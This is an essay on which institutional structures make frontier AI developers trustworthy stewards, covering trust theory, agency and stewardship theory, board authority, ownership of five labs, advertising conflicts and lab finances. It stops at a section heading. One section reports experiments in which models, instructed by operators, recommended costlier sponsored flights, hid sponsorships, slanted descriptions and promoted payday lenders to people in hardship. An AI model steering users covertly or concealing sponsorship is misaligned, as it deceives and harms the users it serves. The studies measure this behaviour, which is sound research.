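# Which institutional structures make AI developers trustworthy stewards of powerful AI

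## Trust, trustworthiness and stewardship

A small number of companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, the AI arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Their decisions about building, testing and releasing models affect many people who have no say in them. A steward holds power over something for the benefit of others, rather than as an owner free to use it at will. The question of what would make an AI company a good steward draws on the philosophy of trust, the economics of organisations and corporate law.

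Suppose a company has trained a model, and its own tests suggest the model could help an attacker shut down a power grid. The tests are inconclusive, and the staff who ran them disagree. Two rivals are perhaps a month behind. Nobody outside the company has seen the model or the results. The company then announces that it has investigated and that the model is safe to release. What would justify relying on that announcement?

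Even finding out who makes such a decision can be difficult. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group at OpenAI assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides. A safety committee within OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release. Anthropic's share prospectus is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board.

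### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to plan on it happening, even with doubts, as people do with alarm clocks. Trust involves more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* traces one influential explanation to the philosopher Annette Baier, who looked at how people react to failure. People are disappointed when a clock breaks, but betrayed when a friend breaks a promise. People also usually trust someone *to do* something in particular. A bank might sensibly trust an AI company to keep its service running but not to judge when a model is too dangerous to sell.

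Trust is an attitude people have toward an AI developer, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the developer. For the public's purposes, a developer is trustworthy if people would be right to rely on it, whether or not they do. People can trust a fraudulent company and distrust an honest one, so surveys of public confidence in AI companies are weak evidence of which companies deserve that confidence.

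Trust is needed when people cannot check what another party does. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", regardless of whether that party can monitor or control the other. Predictability alone does not produce this willingness. In the paper's example, a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees know what he will do, so they keep bad news to themselves.

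Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a company or only rely on it. Katherine Hawley thought that people could rely on groups but that talk of trusting them added nothing. As *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) explains, she argued that an organisation's statements come out of internal procedures, so nobody stands behind them as a speaker stands behind her word. She also argued that much of the resentment people seem to feel towards organisations is really aimed at individual members or at wider social structures. Bennett accepts much of the point about resentment but rejects Hawley's conclusion, because a group can take on commitments and can have the capacity to act on them. For Bennett, this is enough to distinguish trusting a group from merely relying on it.

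His example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water applies well to AI. A worried resident can take the company at its word, study the evidence it files with the regulator, or test the waste water herself. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so they have only the company's word and whatever evidence it chooses, or is legally required, to disclose.

### Three accounts of trustworthiness

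Hardin (2002) argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* that I trust you because you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. He called this "encapsulated interest". The account suits commerce because it does not require anyone to be kind. A company that would lose its customers after a serious accident has a reason to prevent one.

The standard objection to encapsulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, concerns an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them nearby and daydream about them. They would object if they knew, but because they don't, he can ignore that interest without damaging the relationship. Encapsulation protects only interests whose neglect would cause such damage, which leaves two large gaps for an AI company. Users may never trace a harm back to the model that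 caused it, and the people who lose their electricity may not be customers, so they would have no relationship to break off. Competition can weaken the protection further, because a company that expects to go out of business if it falls behind has few future customers to lose by releasing too early.

On Hawley's own account, to be trustworthy in some respect, "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats her example of a colleague who reliably brings too much lunch to work. You may come to rely on the leftovers, but he never committed to feeding you, so he does not betray you if he eats everything one day. Commitments can be explicit or implicit, and a role can confer them. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) extends the idea to public officials,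 for whom the main question is whether they fulfil their commitments rather than whether they aim to serve your interests in particular.

This standard is useful to outsiders, who can compare a published promise with later conduct more easily than they can judge motives. But a company can meet it more easily by promising less. Implicit commitments are hard to specify, and Andrew Kirton has argued that people sometimes trust others to depart from a commitment. In his example, an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers saved the officers first anyway. A member of the public who hopes that directors will put safety above what they owe investors is in a similar position.

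Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting party for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would lack integrity unless the trusting party accepted that principle. Each factor can vary in degree independently of the others, and too little of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties before any direct dealings.

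Mayer and colleagues designed the model to describe how one specific party in an organisation perceives another. It therefore explains who gets trusted, which skilled publicity can influence. Using it to test companies requires evidence of their ability, benevolence and integrity rather than impressions.

The three accounts can lead to quite different judgments of the same company. Suppose a developer has excellent engineers, sells mainly to banks and hospitals, and has published no limits on what it will release. Its customers would leave after an accident, so on Hardin's account they have good grounds for trust. On Hawley's account, there is little to trust it with, unless its role implies a commitment that it never stated. On the third model, it rates highly for ability, but its benevolence remains undetermined.

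Now suppose that the company promises to withhold any model that fails certain tests, and keeps the promise at great expense, but loses the engineers who knew how to design the tests. Keeping the promise makes the company more trustworthy on Hawley's account, but losing the engineers makes it less competent. On Hardin's account, any change in its trustworthiness depends on what the customers notice. It would be a mistake to average these assessments for a decision as serious as the one about the power grid, because neither good intentions nor a kept promise makes up for a test that misses the danger.

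### Restraint or discretion

Economists call a closely related difficulty the principal-agent problem. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. If each looks after their own welfare, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, and the agent can spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that they will avoid certain harmful actions or pay compensation for them. The agent's decisions will normally still diverge somewhat from the principal's interests, and the cost of that divergence is the "residual loss". Agency costs are the sum of these three costs.

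TheoryHub's *Agency Theory* lists the conditions under which agents can get away with hidden misconduct: they know more than the principal about their actions, they want different things, and the contract cannot cover every case. The company with the dangerous model meets all of these conditions toward the public. But the public has no contract with the company, so it is not a principal in Jensen and Meckling's sense; in their analysis, the principals are the investors. Managers could serve investors faultlessly and still release the model, because most of the harm from a blackout falls on other people. Aligning managers more closely with shareholders might even make release more likely.

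Jensen and Meckling also warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions. They saw its behaviour as similar to a market's, the result of many people with conflicting aims dealing with one another under contracts. This view fits poorly with the idea of trusting a company, though it fits better with Bennett's version of that idea. A company's capacity to keep a commitment depends on who can overrule whom and who gets paid for what, and that capacity has to survive changes of staff.

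James Davis and David Schoorman, who also co-wrote the trust model, set out stewardship theory with Lex Donaldson in 1997. *A Stewardship Cost Perspective on the Governance of Delegation Relationships* (Krzeminska and Zeyen, 2016) describes stewards as managers who identify with the organisation and its goals and are motivated by the work itself. In this account, they perform best when they are involved and trusted, and monitoring and financial rewards do little to align their goals with the organisation's. Stewardship theory therefore recommends combining the jobs of board chair and chief executive, which agency theory recommends separating. *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (Donaldson and Davis, 1991) tested the two recommendations against shareholder returns and found some support for the stewardship view.

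Shareholder returns, however, do not measure harm to outsiders. Krzeminska and Zeyen describe the wider evidence on stewardship as far from conclusive, in part because researchers measure stewardship in incompatible ways. *Coexisting Agency and Stewardship Governance in Family Firms* (2017) cites studies that found both self-serving managers and stewards in the same type of business. Motives are hidden and easy to fake, so whoever appoints a steward has to choose well at the start. Sincere stewards can also fail, through groupthink or growing attachment to a failing plan. A founder who sincerely believes the world is safer if his own company builds powerful AI first seems especially prone to these failures.

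The disagreement is narrower than it looks. *Stewardship theory* (2017) argues that a board's accountability is as relevant under stewardship theory as under agency theory. Supervising a good steward wastes time and may strain the relationship, but failing to supervise a bad one could, in the power-grid case, do irreversible damage. When the possible harm is that serious, there is a good case for restraining managers even if most of them are honest.

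### Formal and real authority

Restraint works only if the people with the right to say no can use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a principal (say, a board) and an agent (say, a chief executive) choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. The board learns the values with probability *E*, and the executive learns them with probability *e*. An informed board picks its own favourite, worth *B*. An uninformed board accepts the informed executive's proposal, which is worth *αB* to it on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of its own inquiries, the board can expect:

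*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the right to decide can be worth in practice. Suppose that the board informs itself in 20% of cases and the executive is informed in 90%. The board then makes its own choice in 20% of cases and approves the executive's choice in 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough to act. If *α* is 0.9, the board expects about 0.85*B*, and the arrangement does little damage. If *α* is 0.3, the board expects only about 0.42*B*, although its legal powers are the same.

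In the model, subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them usually have to rubber-stamp it. A close race between AI companies makes many decisions urgent. Subordinates may also pass on less information when their aims differ sharply from those of a superior who can overrule them.

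The basic model assumes that the executive's favourite project always has some positive value for the board, so approving it blindly makes sense. That assumption does not hold for a dangerous release. If one project in a hundred could be a catastrophe, a board that does not understand the proposal may do better to refuse it. An AI company's directors therefore need their own source of information and a rule that nothing is released until they have used it.

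OpenAI's experience in 2023 points to a source of real authority that the model, which deals mainly with information, does not cover. The board had the right to dismiss Altman and did so on November 17. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

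### Five developers in December 2026

The five companies allocate formal authority differently. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since the two merged in February (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Three of the rows below include supervoting shares, which carry more votes than their economic stake.

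| Developer | Owner | Legal form | Main revenue | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders, investors and, since November 2026, public shareholders | PBC | Paid access to its models | A trust appoints four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit (26%); investors and staff | PBC under nonprofit control | Subscriptions and paid access to its models | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director |
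| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Part of an ordinary corporation | Advertising (Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders; the founders hold supervoting shares |
| Meta | Public shareholders, including its founder | Ordinary corporation | Advertising | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds supervoting shares |
| xAI | SpaceX | Part of an ordinary corporation | Satellite internet and rocket launches (SpaceX) | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk holds supervoting shares |

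Some boards in the last column oversee more than AI. Alphabet's board also oversees a search engine and a video platform, and SpaceX's oversees a rocket business, so the risk of overload that Aghion and Tirole describe is greater for them than for the board of a company that does little besides AI.

To judge whether to rely on an AI company, people need to know more than who elects its board. They need to know what the company stands to gain or lose by protecting the people its models affect. They also need to know who has the power to stop it, and whether those people know enough to use that power in time. The other considerations are whether the company has kept its commitments when doing so was against its interests, and to whom outside the company it must explain itself, with what consequences if the explanation is not good enough.

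## Conflict of interest: advertising-funded AI

Sergey Brin and Larry Page were graduate students at Stanford when they described their prototype search engine, Google, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). In an appendix on advertising, they predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". For example, Google's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and they thought a search engine paid by phone companies would struggle to justify showing it. They added that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want. Google began selling ads two years later. Advertising now brings in most of Alphabet's revenue and nearly all of Meta's.

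Brin and Page were describing a conflict of interest, in which the party acting for you gains from acting against your interest. A financial adviser who earns commission on the funds she recommends has one even if she has never given bad advice. The problem may be worse with chatbots than with search engines, because people often ask a chatbot for a recommendation and see only one answer.

### How advertising divides a provider's loyalty

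People who use a free chatbot pay nothing for it, so advertisers who want to reach them can become a source of income. That income is roughly:

users × messages per user × ads per message × price per ad

A provider can increase it by making a better product, but can also increase the last three terms in ways that users would not choose. Showing more ads per message is the obvious way, but the others matter more.

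The price of an ad depends heavily on data about the person who will see it. A hotel will pay more to reach someone planning a trip to its city than to reach a stranger. People often tell a chatbot about their plans, budgets and worries in more detail than they would type into a search box. The details that improve an answer also make the user easier to sell to, so the provider has a reason to keep those details for longer than the answer requires and to combine them with whatever else it knows about the user.

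When ads fund an AI assistant, someone who gets a complete answer and leaves sees fewer ads than someone who chats for another ten minutes. Under a flat monthly subscription, each extra message uses computing power and brings the provider no extra money, although people still have to find the service worth renewing.

Advertising can also affect the answer itself, and the pressure depends on what advertisers pay for. If they pay whenever an ad appears, the provider is paid whether or not the user acts on it. If they pay per click, or bid according to how many purchases follow, the provider earns more when the user acts. Suppose someone asks which laptop to buy and the best advice is to keep the old one. That advice makes the user less likely to click on the laptop ad below it. If the company tests two versions of its assistant and keeps the one that earns more, the answers can gradually shift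 towards encouraging purchases without anyone deciding that they should.

A travel example gives a sense of how strong the conflict has to be before it changes a recommendation. An assistant on a booking site can recommend a sponsored flight at $1,350 or an equally good one at $600. The airline pays the site a 10% commission on the sponsored flight, and the site earns nothing on the other. Recommending the sponsored flight gains the company $135 and costs the user $750. Let *w* be the weight that the assistant gives to the user's interest, between 0 and 1, with the remaining 1 − *w* going to the company's. The assistant picks the sponsored flight only if:

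135(1 − *w*) > 750*w*

This means *w* must be below 135/885, or about 15%. With a 20% commission the threshold rises to about 26%, and with a 1% commission it falls below 2%. An assistant that cared much about the user would not make this recommendation.

The company's interest can more easily change the assistant's choice when the options are nearly equal for the user. If the sponsored flight costs $650, the company gains $65 and the user loses only $50, so the assistant picks that flight even if it gives the user's interest slightly more weight than the company's. Few users would notice a $50 difference, so bias is most likely where it is hardest to detect. Small losses can still add up across many users.

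The arrangement in the original example is also wasteful, because the user loses $750 and the company keeps only $135 of it. Both would be better off if the user paid the company $200 for an honest recommendation. But the user can't easily tell an honest recommendation from a biased one, and a company that took the fee could take the commission too.

### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

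*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 models in almost exactly this position. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site. Its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, named three sponsoring airlines and included a request to favour them. The model then received a message from a customer who needed to fly to Mumbai, along with details of two flights, a sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one costing $500 to $699.

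The study covers seven scenarios. An assistant might recommend the more expensive of two equal products, interrupt a purchase to promote a sponsor, or describe the sponsor's product in slanted terms. It might conceal the sponsorship or a drawback such as the price. It might send the user to a sponsor for a task the assistant could do itself, or promote a sponsor that is likely to harm the user. The researchers generally ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, with some in well-paid professions and others in more difficult circumstances.

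When the choice was simply between two flights, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored one more than half the time. Results for four of the developers' models follow, with ranges covering different reasoning settings and customers.

| Behaviour (% of trials) | Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 83 | 50 | 37 | 28 |
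| Brought up the sponsored flight after the customer had chosen another | 100 | 81–94 | 66–93 | 56–90 |
| Having brought it up, described it more favourably | 93–97 | 18–51 | 3–34 | 0–4 |
| Having brought it up, did not disclose the sponsorship | 35–38 | 81–99 | 65–74 | 95–100 |
| Solved a maths problem, then promoted a sponsored study service | 47 | 0 | 39 | 25 |
| Promoted a payday lender to someone short of money | 60 or more | 71 | 60 or more | 0–1 |

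No model did well on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the payday lender but was the worst of the four at disclosing sponsorship. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick concealed sponsorship in 74% to 96% of cases and never promoted the study service. The exact percentages need some caution because Wu and colleagues report a few of them inconsistently. They give both 27% and 0% for Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations to poorer customers. Their text also gives lower rates for Claude's interruptions than their results table, which is the source of the figures above.

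The researchers told the models to show favouritism, so the study measures how far models comply with an operator who wants to steer customers, not how often ChatGPT or any other live product misleads people. An operator that never gave such an instruction might see none of this behaviour. Most of these models will not reliably protect customers from such an instruction, though, so that protection evidently has to come from the company.

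The payday-loan result is more troubling than the others. The researchers told the models to promote the sponsoring lenders only when the models believed it was necessary for the user's benefit. The users included someone who could not afford a younger brother's insulin and someone who had just gambled away their savings. A model could have fully followed the instruction without mentioning the lenders, and Claude 4.5 Opus almost never mentioned them.

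On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the better-off customers and 49% of the others. The commission, which Wu and colleagues varied between 1% and 20%, influenced recommendations less consistently than the customer's wealth did. The models therefore seem to have been following a request, and following it less often when the customer seemed unable to afford the flight, rather than maximising the company's income. Many became more favourable to customers when the researchers told them to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

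*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) partially replicated the experiments, with fewer trials and no models from Anthropic, xAI or Meta. It tested twelve models, of which only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were among the original 23. The other ten, all open-weight models that anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and each did so more often for wealthier customers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

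These patterns support the original study better than the closest numerical match. Maier and colleagues compare their regression estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, with the original 0.86, but the two appear to be on different scales. Theirs is in log-odds, where 0.81 corresponds to a probability of about 69%, while the original estimates all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. Absolute rates also depend on the scoring method. Both teams used another language model to classify the replies, and Maier and colleagues got a sponsored rate of 47%, 65% or 71% for the same set of replies, depending on which model classified them.

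The follow-up study also let the user push back, which the original study had not done. Adding a short request to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one cut the rate from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the two OpenAI models. The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests, since simply asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule cut the open-weight rate to 2.4%. Most of the benefit probably came from stating a clear criterion, which is easier to do for a flight than for a medicine or mortgage and helps only if the better option is on the list.

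The payday-loan result was, if anything, stronger in the replication. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for keywords, including general phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans could count as a promotion. They inspected 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, because the error rate could be nearly 10% even if all 30 were counted correctly. The promotion rate would still be very high with an overcount of that size.

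Neither set of flight experiments shows how often covert steering would change what real people do, because the customers in both were prompts that the researchers wrote. People may well resist a chatbot that argues against a view they already hold. They have less reason to resist when shopping, because they often have no settled view, have asked for a recommendation, and may act on it within minutes.

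### Ads in chatbots today

OpenAI is the clearest test case because it added ads to a product that people already used for advice. Altman had previously warned that ads could erode trust, as Search Engine Land noted when the company announced its plans. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, the company set out five principles:

- Advertising supports its mission of making AI benefit everyone.
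- Ads do not influence answers, and are always separate and clearly labelled.
- Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts user trust ahead of revenue.

These principles address all three pressures described above, but they are the company's own statements. The privacy principle is also narrower than it may sound. Advertisers don't see users' chats, but OpenAI uses them to target the ads it sells. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads.

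The test began in the United States on February 9, for adults on the free tier and the cheapest paid tier, Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive subscriptions have no ads. Free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI said at the launch that it would not show ads near topics such as health, mental health and politics, or to people it believed to be under 18.

OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. By the end of August, it had tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries and an annualised run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026) put the number of countries at 63 by September 24. In early December, after the Cyber Monday sales, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the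 run rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

OpenAI is still far from being an advertising-funded platform, meaning a company that earns most of its revenue by selling access to its users' attention. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Ads therefore brought in roughly 4% to 6% of revenue. The Information reported that OpenAI's internal forecasts, which are speculative, put ad revenue at $102 billion in 2030, or 36% of a total of $284 billion.

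OpenAI has also changed how it charges advertisers. Most campaigns now use pay-per-click pricing or bidding based on outcomes such as purchases, so its income depends more on what users do after reading an answer. Advertisers can install a "pixel", code that reports what visitors do on their websites. They can also use "custom audiences", which on other platforms usually means targeting people on a list that the advertiser supplies. In February OpenAI had promised guardrails against narrow targeting. Custom audiences are compatible with that promise if the lists have to be large, but outsiders would need to know the rules to check this.

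Separating ads from answers can make the ads less valuable. Alex Yip of the analytics company AppsFlyer told AdExchanger that a paid placement might not appeal to users once the model has identified the best options and prices. An advertiser could respond by offering a discount, which would help the user, but the platform could also respond by weakening the separation. OpenAI says it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, a phrase that could cover anything from a harmless shopping tool to an ad that reads like part of the conversation.

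Google instead put ads into AI features of its existing search business. Maier and colleagues note that it extended them to AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and to eleven more countries by that December. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot, which is a weaker commitment than a promise. AI Overviews also complicates the idea of a clean separation between answers and ads, since Google writes the summary and sells the space around it, as it has long done with search results.

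In October 2025 Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health and politics for this purpose, and it initially left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users elsewhere could adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to opt out was to not use the assistant. Even if the assistant's answers contain no ads, Meta still has a conflict of interest over user data, because what people tell the assistant can raise the price Meta charges for ads on its other services.

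Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that his social network, X, would let them pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's chatbot. This would remove the separation between ads and answers that OpenAI promises, leaving only disclosure to protect users.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers and product placements that users had not asked for, and it mocked chatbot ads in a Super Bowl campaign the same month. Its reasons were much like those above, including that ads would reward it for prolonging conversations. It also said that it would explain itself if it ever needed to revisit the decision, so the pledge is a policy it can revoke. The pledge probably cost Anthropic fairly little revenue, because it dominates the market for selling AI to businesses, as Landymore notes,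 whereas OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom do not pay. The pledge removes a real conflict of interest from Claude, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if keeping a promise cost it a lot of money.

### From selling ads to guarding dangerous models

The argument that selling ads makes a company a bad steward of a model that could help an attacker shut down a power grid rests on several claims, some much stronger than others.

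Advertising gives a company reasons to act against its users' interests, though within limits. Users who notice that they are getting bad advice may leave, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a platform's survival often depends on giving users a good experience. Users also have an interest in having the product at all. OpenAI argues that ads help keep ChatGPT free, and for someone who cannot afford a subscription, an assistant with ads below its answers may be much better than none.

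Access is a good argument for having some ads, but it does not justify slanted answers. Ads also haven't paid for much so far. A run rate of $3 billion across a billion weekly users is about $3 per user a year, compared with $96 for a Go subscription. The conflict also falls unevenly, since people who can afford a more expensive plan avoid it, while everyone else must accept either the conflict or fewer messages.

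The concern also depends on companies acting on these incentives, and there is little evidence that they do. Newspapers have long tried, with mixed success, to keep ad sales separate from reporting, and an AI company can do something similar. OpenAI executive Assad Awan described ads as technically and visually separate from the model's answers, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. If a separate system picks the ad after the model has written its answer, the model has no sponsor to favour. The flight experiments show what could happen if a company removed that separation, but they are not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

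Outsiders can partly check whether advertising influences a model's answers by putting the same questions, thousands of times, to accounts with and without ads and seeing whether the answers with ads encourage buying something more often. Differences between the models behind the two kinds of account would complicate the comparison, and the test would miss a shift that affected every account equally. It would still be better evidence than the company's own report that its measures of user trust have not fallen.

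The weakest claim is that a company's conduct towards its users predicts its conduct with dangerous capabilities. The conflict in advertising is mainly between a company and its users, whereas many victims of a blackout caused by its model would never have used the product. Advertisers gain nothing from a model's ability to attack power stations, and many would leave a company whose model had done so. Companies with or without ads are tempted to release such a model because they fear falling behind rivals and could make money from having the most capable product. A company with a profitable ad business might even depend less on any one model, though whether those profits free it from investors is a separate question.

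An advertising business could plausibly affect how a company handles powerful AI in two ways. First, ad businesses depend on measurement, and managers who have spent years raising clicks and viewing time may give too little weight to a harm that is improbable and hard to measure. This is a conjecture, and a company's record is better evidence of such habits than its source of revenue. Second, an ad platform earns more by putting a feature in front of as many people as possible, and Google and Meta can release a new model to billions of people very quickly. That leaves less time to discover a problem while few people are exposed to it.

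Finally, companies that don't sell ads have comparable conflicts of interest, so the inference doesn't justify favouring them, though people often use it that way. A company that charges for access to its model earns money when customers use it, and would earn nothing from the dangerous model without releasing it. In the power-grid case, Anthropic's no-ads pledge would do nothing to reduce the pressure to release the model.

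Whether a company keeps its promises about ads can still be evidence of its stewardship, because its ads are easier to observe than most safety decisions and keeping the promises can cost money. Landymore cites a *Wall Street Journal* source who said OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in the two months to the end of November and was 20% below what the company had hoped for. In response, a company spokesman pointed to the rapid growth of its advertising business. If OpenAI keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers while it needs the money, that will be some evidence that its commitments hold under commercial pressure. If it redefines "separate" to fit a more profitable format, people would have reason to be more sceptical of its safety commitments too.

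## The incentives of research-focused labs

Research-focused labs are companies that exist to build advanced AI. They fund new models by raising money from investors and selling access to their existing models. Anthropic and OpenAI are the main examples, although OpenAI now sells ads as well. Avoiding ads removes one conflict of interest, but a lab's incentives also depend on what its investors, suppliers, customers and staff want from it, and on how the labs respond to one another. People who distrust ad-funded platforms often assume that these labs have cleaner incentives, but that depends on these pressures.

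### Investors

OpenAI spends far more than it earns. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025, but it lost about $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which draws on audited documents, puts the loss at about $38.5 billion. Spending of $34 billion exceeds revenue by about $21 billion, so the larger loss seems to include other charges.

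OpenAI's losses have continued in 2026. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Including stock-based pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). It is trying to raise $20 billion, which would last about five months at this year's rate, and has had to give investors more time to decide. Borrowing instead would be expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies.

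Anthropic is in a much stronger position. It took in nearly $17 billion in the same quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. The revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. In November Anthropic also completed the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals, before fees:

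| Sale | Buyers | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public offering | Public investors | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders |
| Private placement | AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of this, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's share prospectus that it had already raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

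These differences affect how easily each company could withhold a dangerous model. Suppose that withholding the model in the power-grid case for six months cost either company 20% of its revenue. At third-quarter rates, Anthropic would lose about $7 billion, or 6% of what it kept from the offering. OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, a fifth of the sum it is struggling to raise, and would have to explain the delay to the investors it was asking for money. Shareholders can sell their shares but can't take their money back from the company, so investors have the most influence over a company that will soon need more money from them.

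Anthropic has enough cash that it could survive a bad year, but it can meet its contractual commitments only if its revenue keeps growing. Zinner puts those commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

Advertising profits may not solve this problem, since Meta and Alphabet have both turned to investors to fund AI. If they could pay for it out of profits, they wouldn't need to please new investors and could wait longer for returns. On October 26, 2026, Meta announced a $95 billion share offering to fund its AI spending, its first new stock since 2013 (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) describes the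 sale as the largest equity raise in Meta's history. Google had announced plans earlier in the year to raise $80 billion for the same purpose, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

Advertising profits therefore no longer cover everything these companies want to spend on AI, but they still provide a fallback. Meta could cancel its most expensive AI projects and remain very profitable, whereas OpenAI has no other business. About $60 billion of Meta's offering is in non-voting shares, so the new investors gain little formal power. This independence helps the public only if the company's leaders use it to be careful. They could also use it to keep funding a reckless project after outside investors would have given up.

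### Suppliers who own shares

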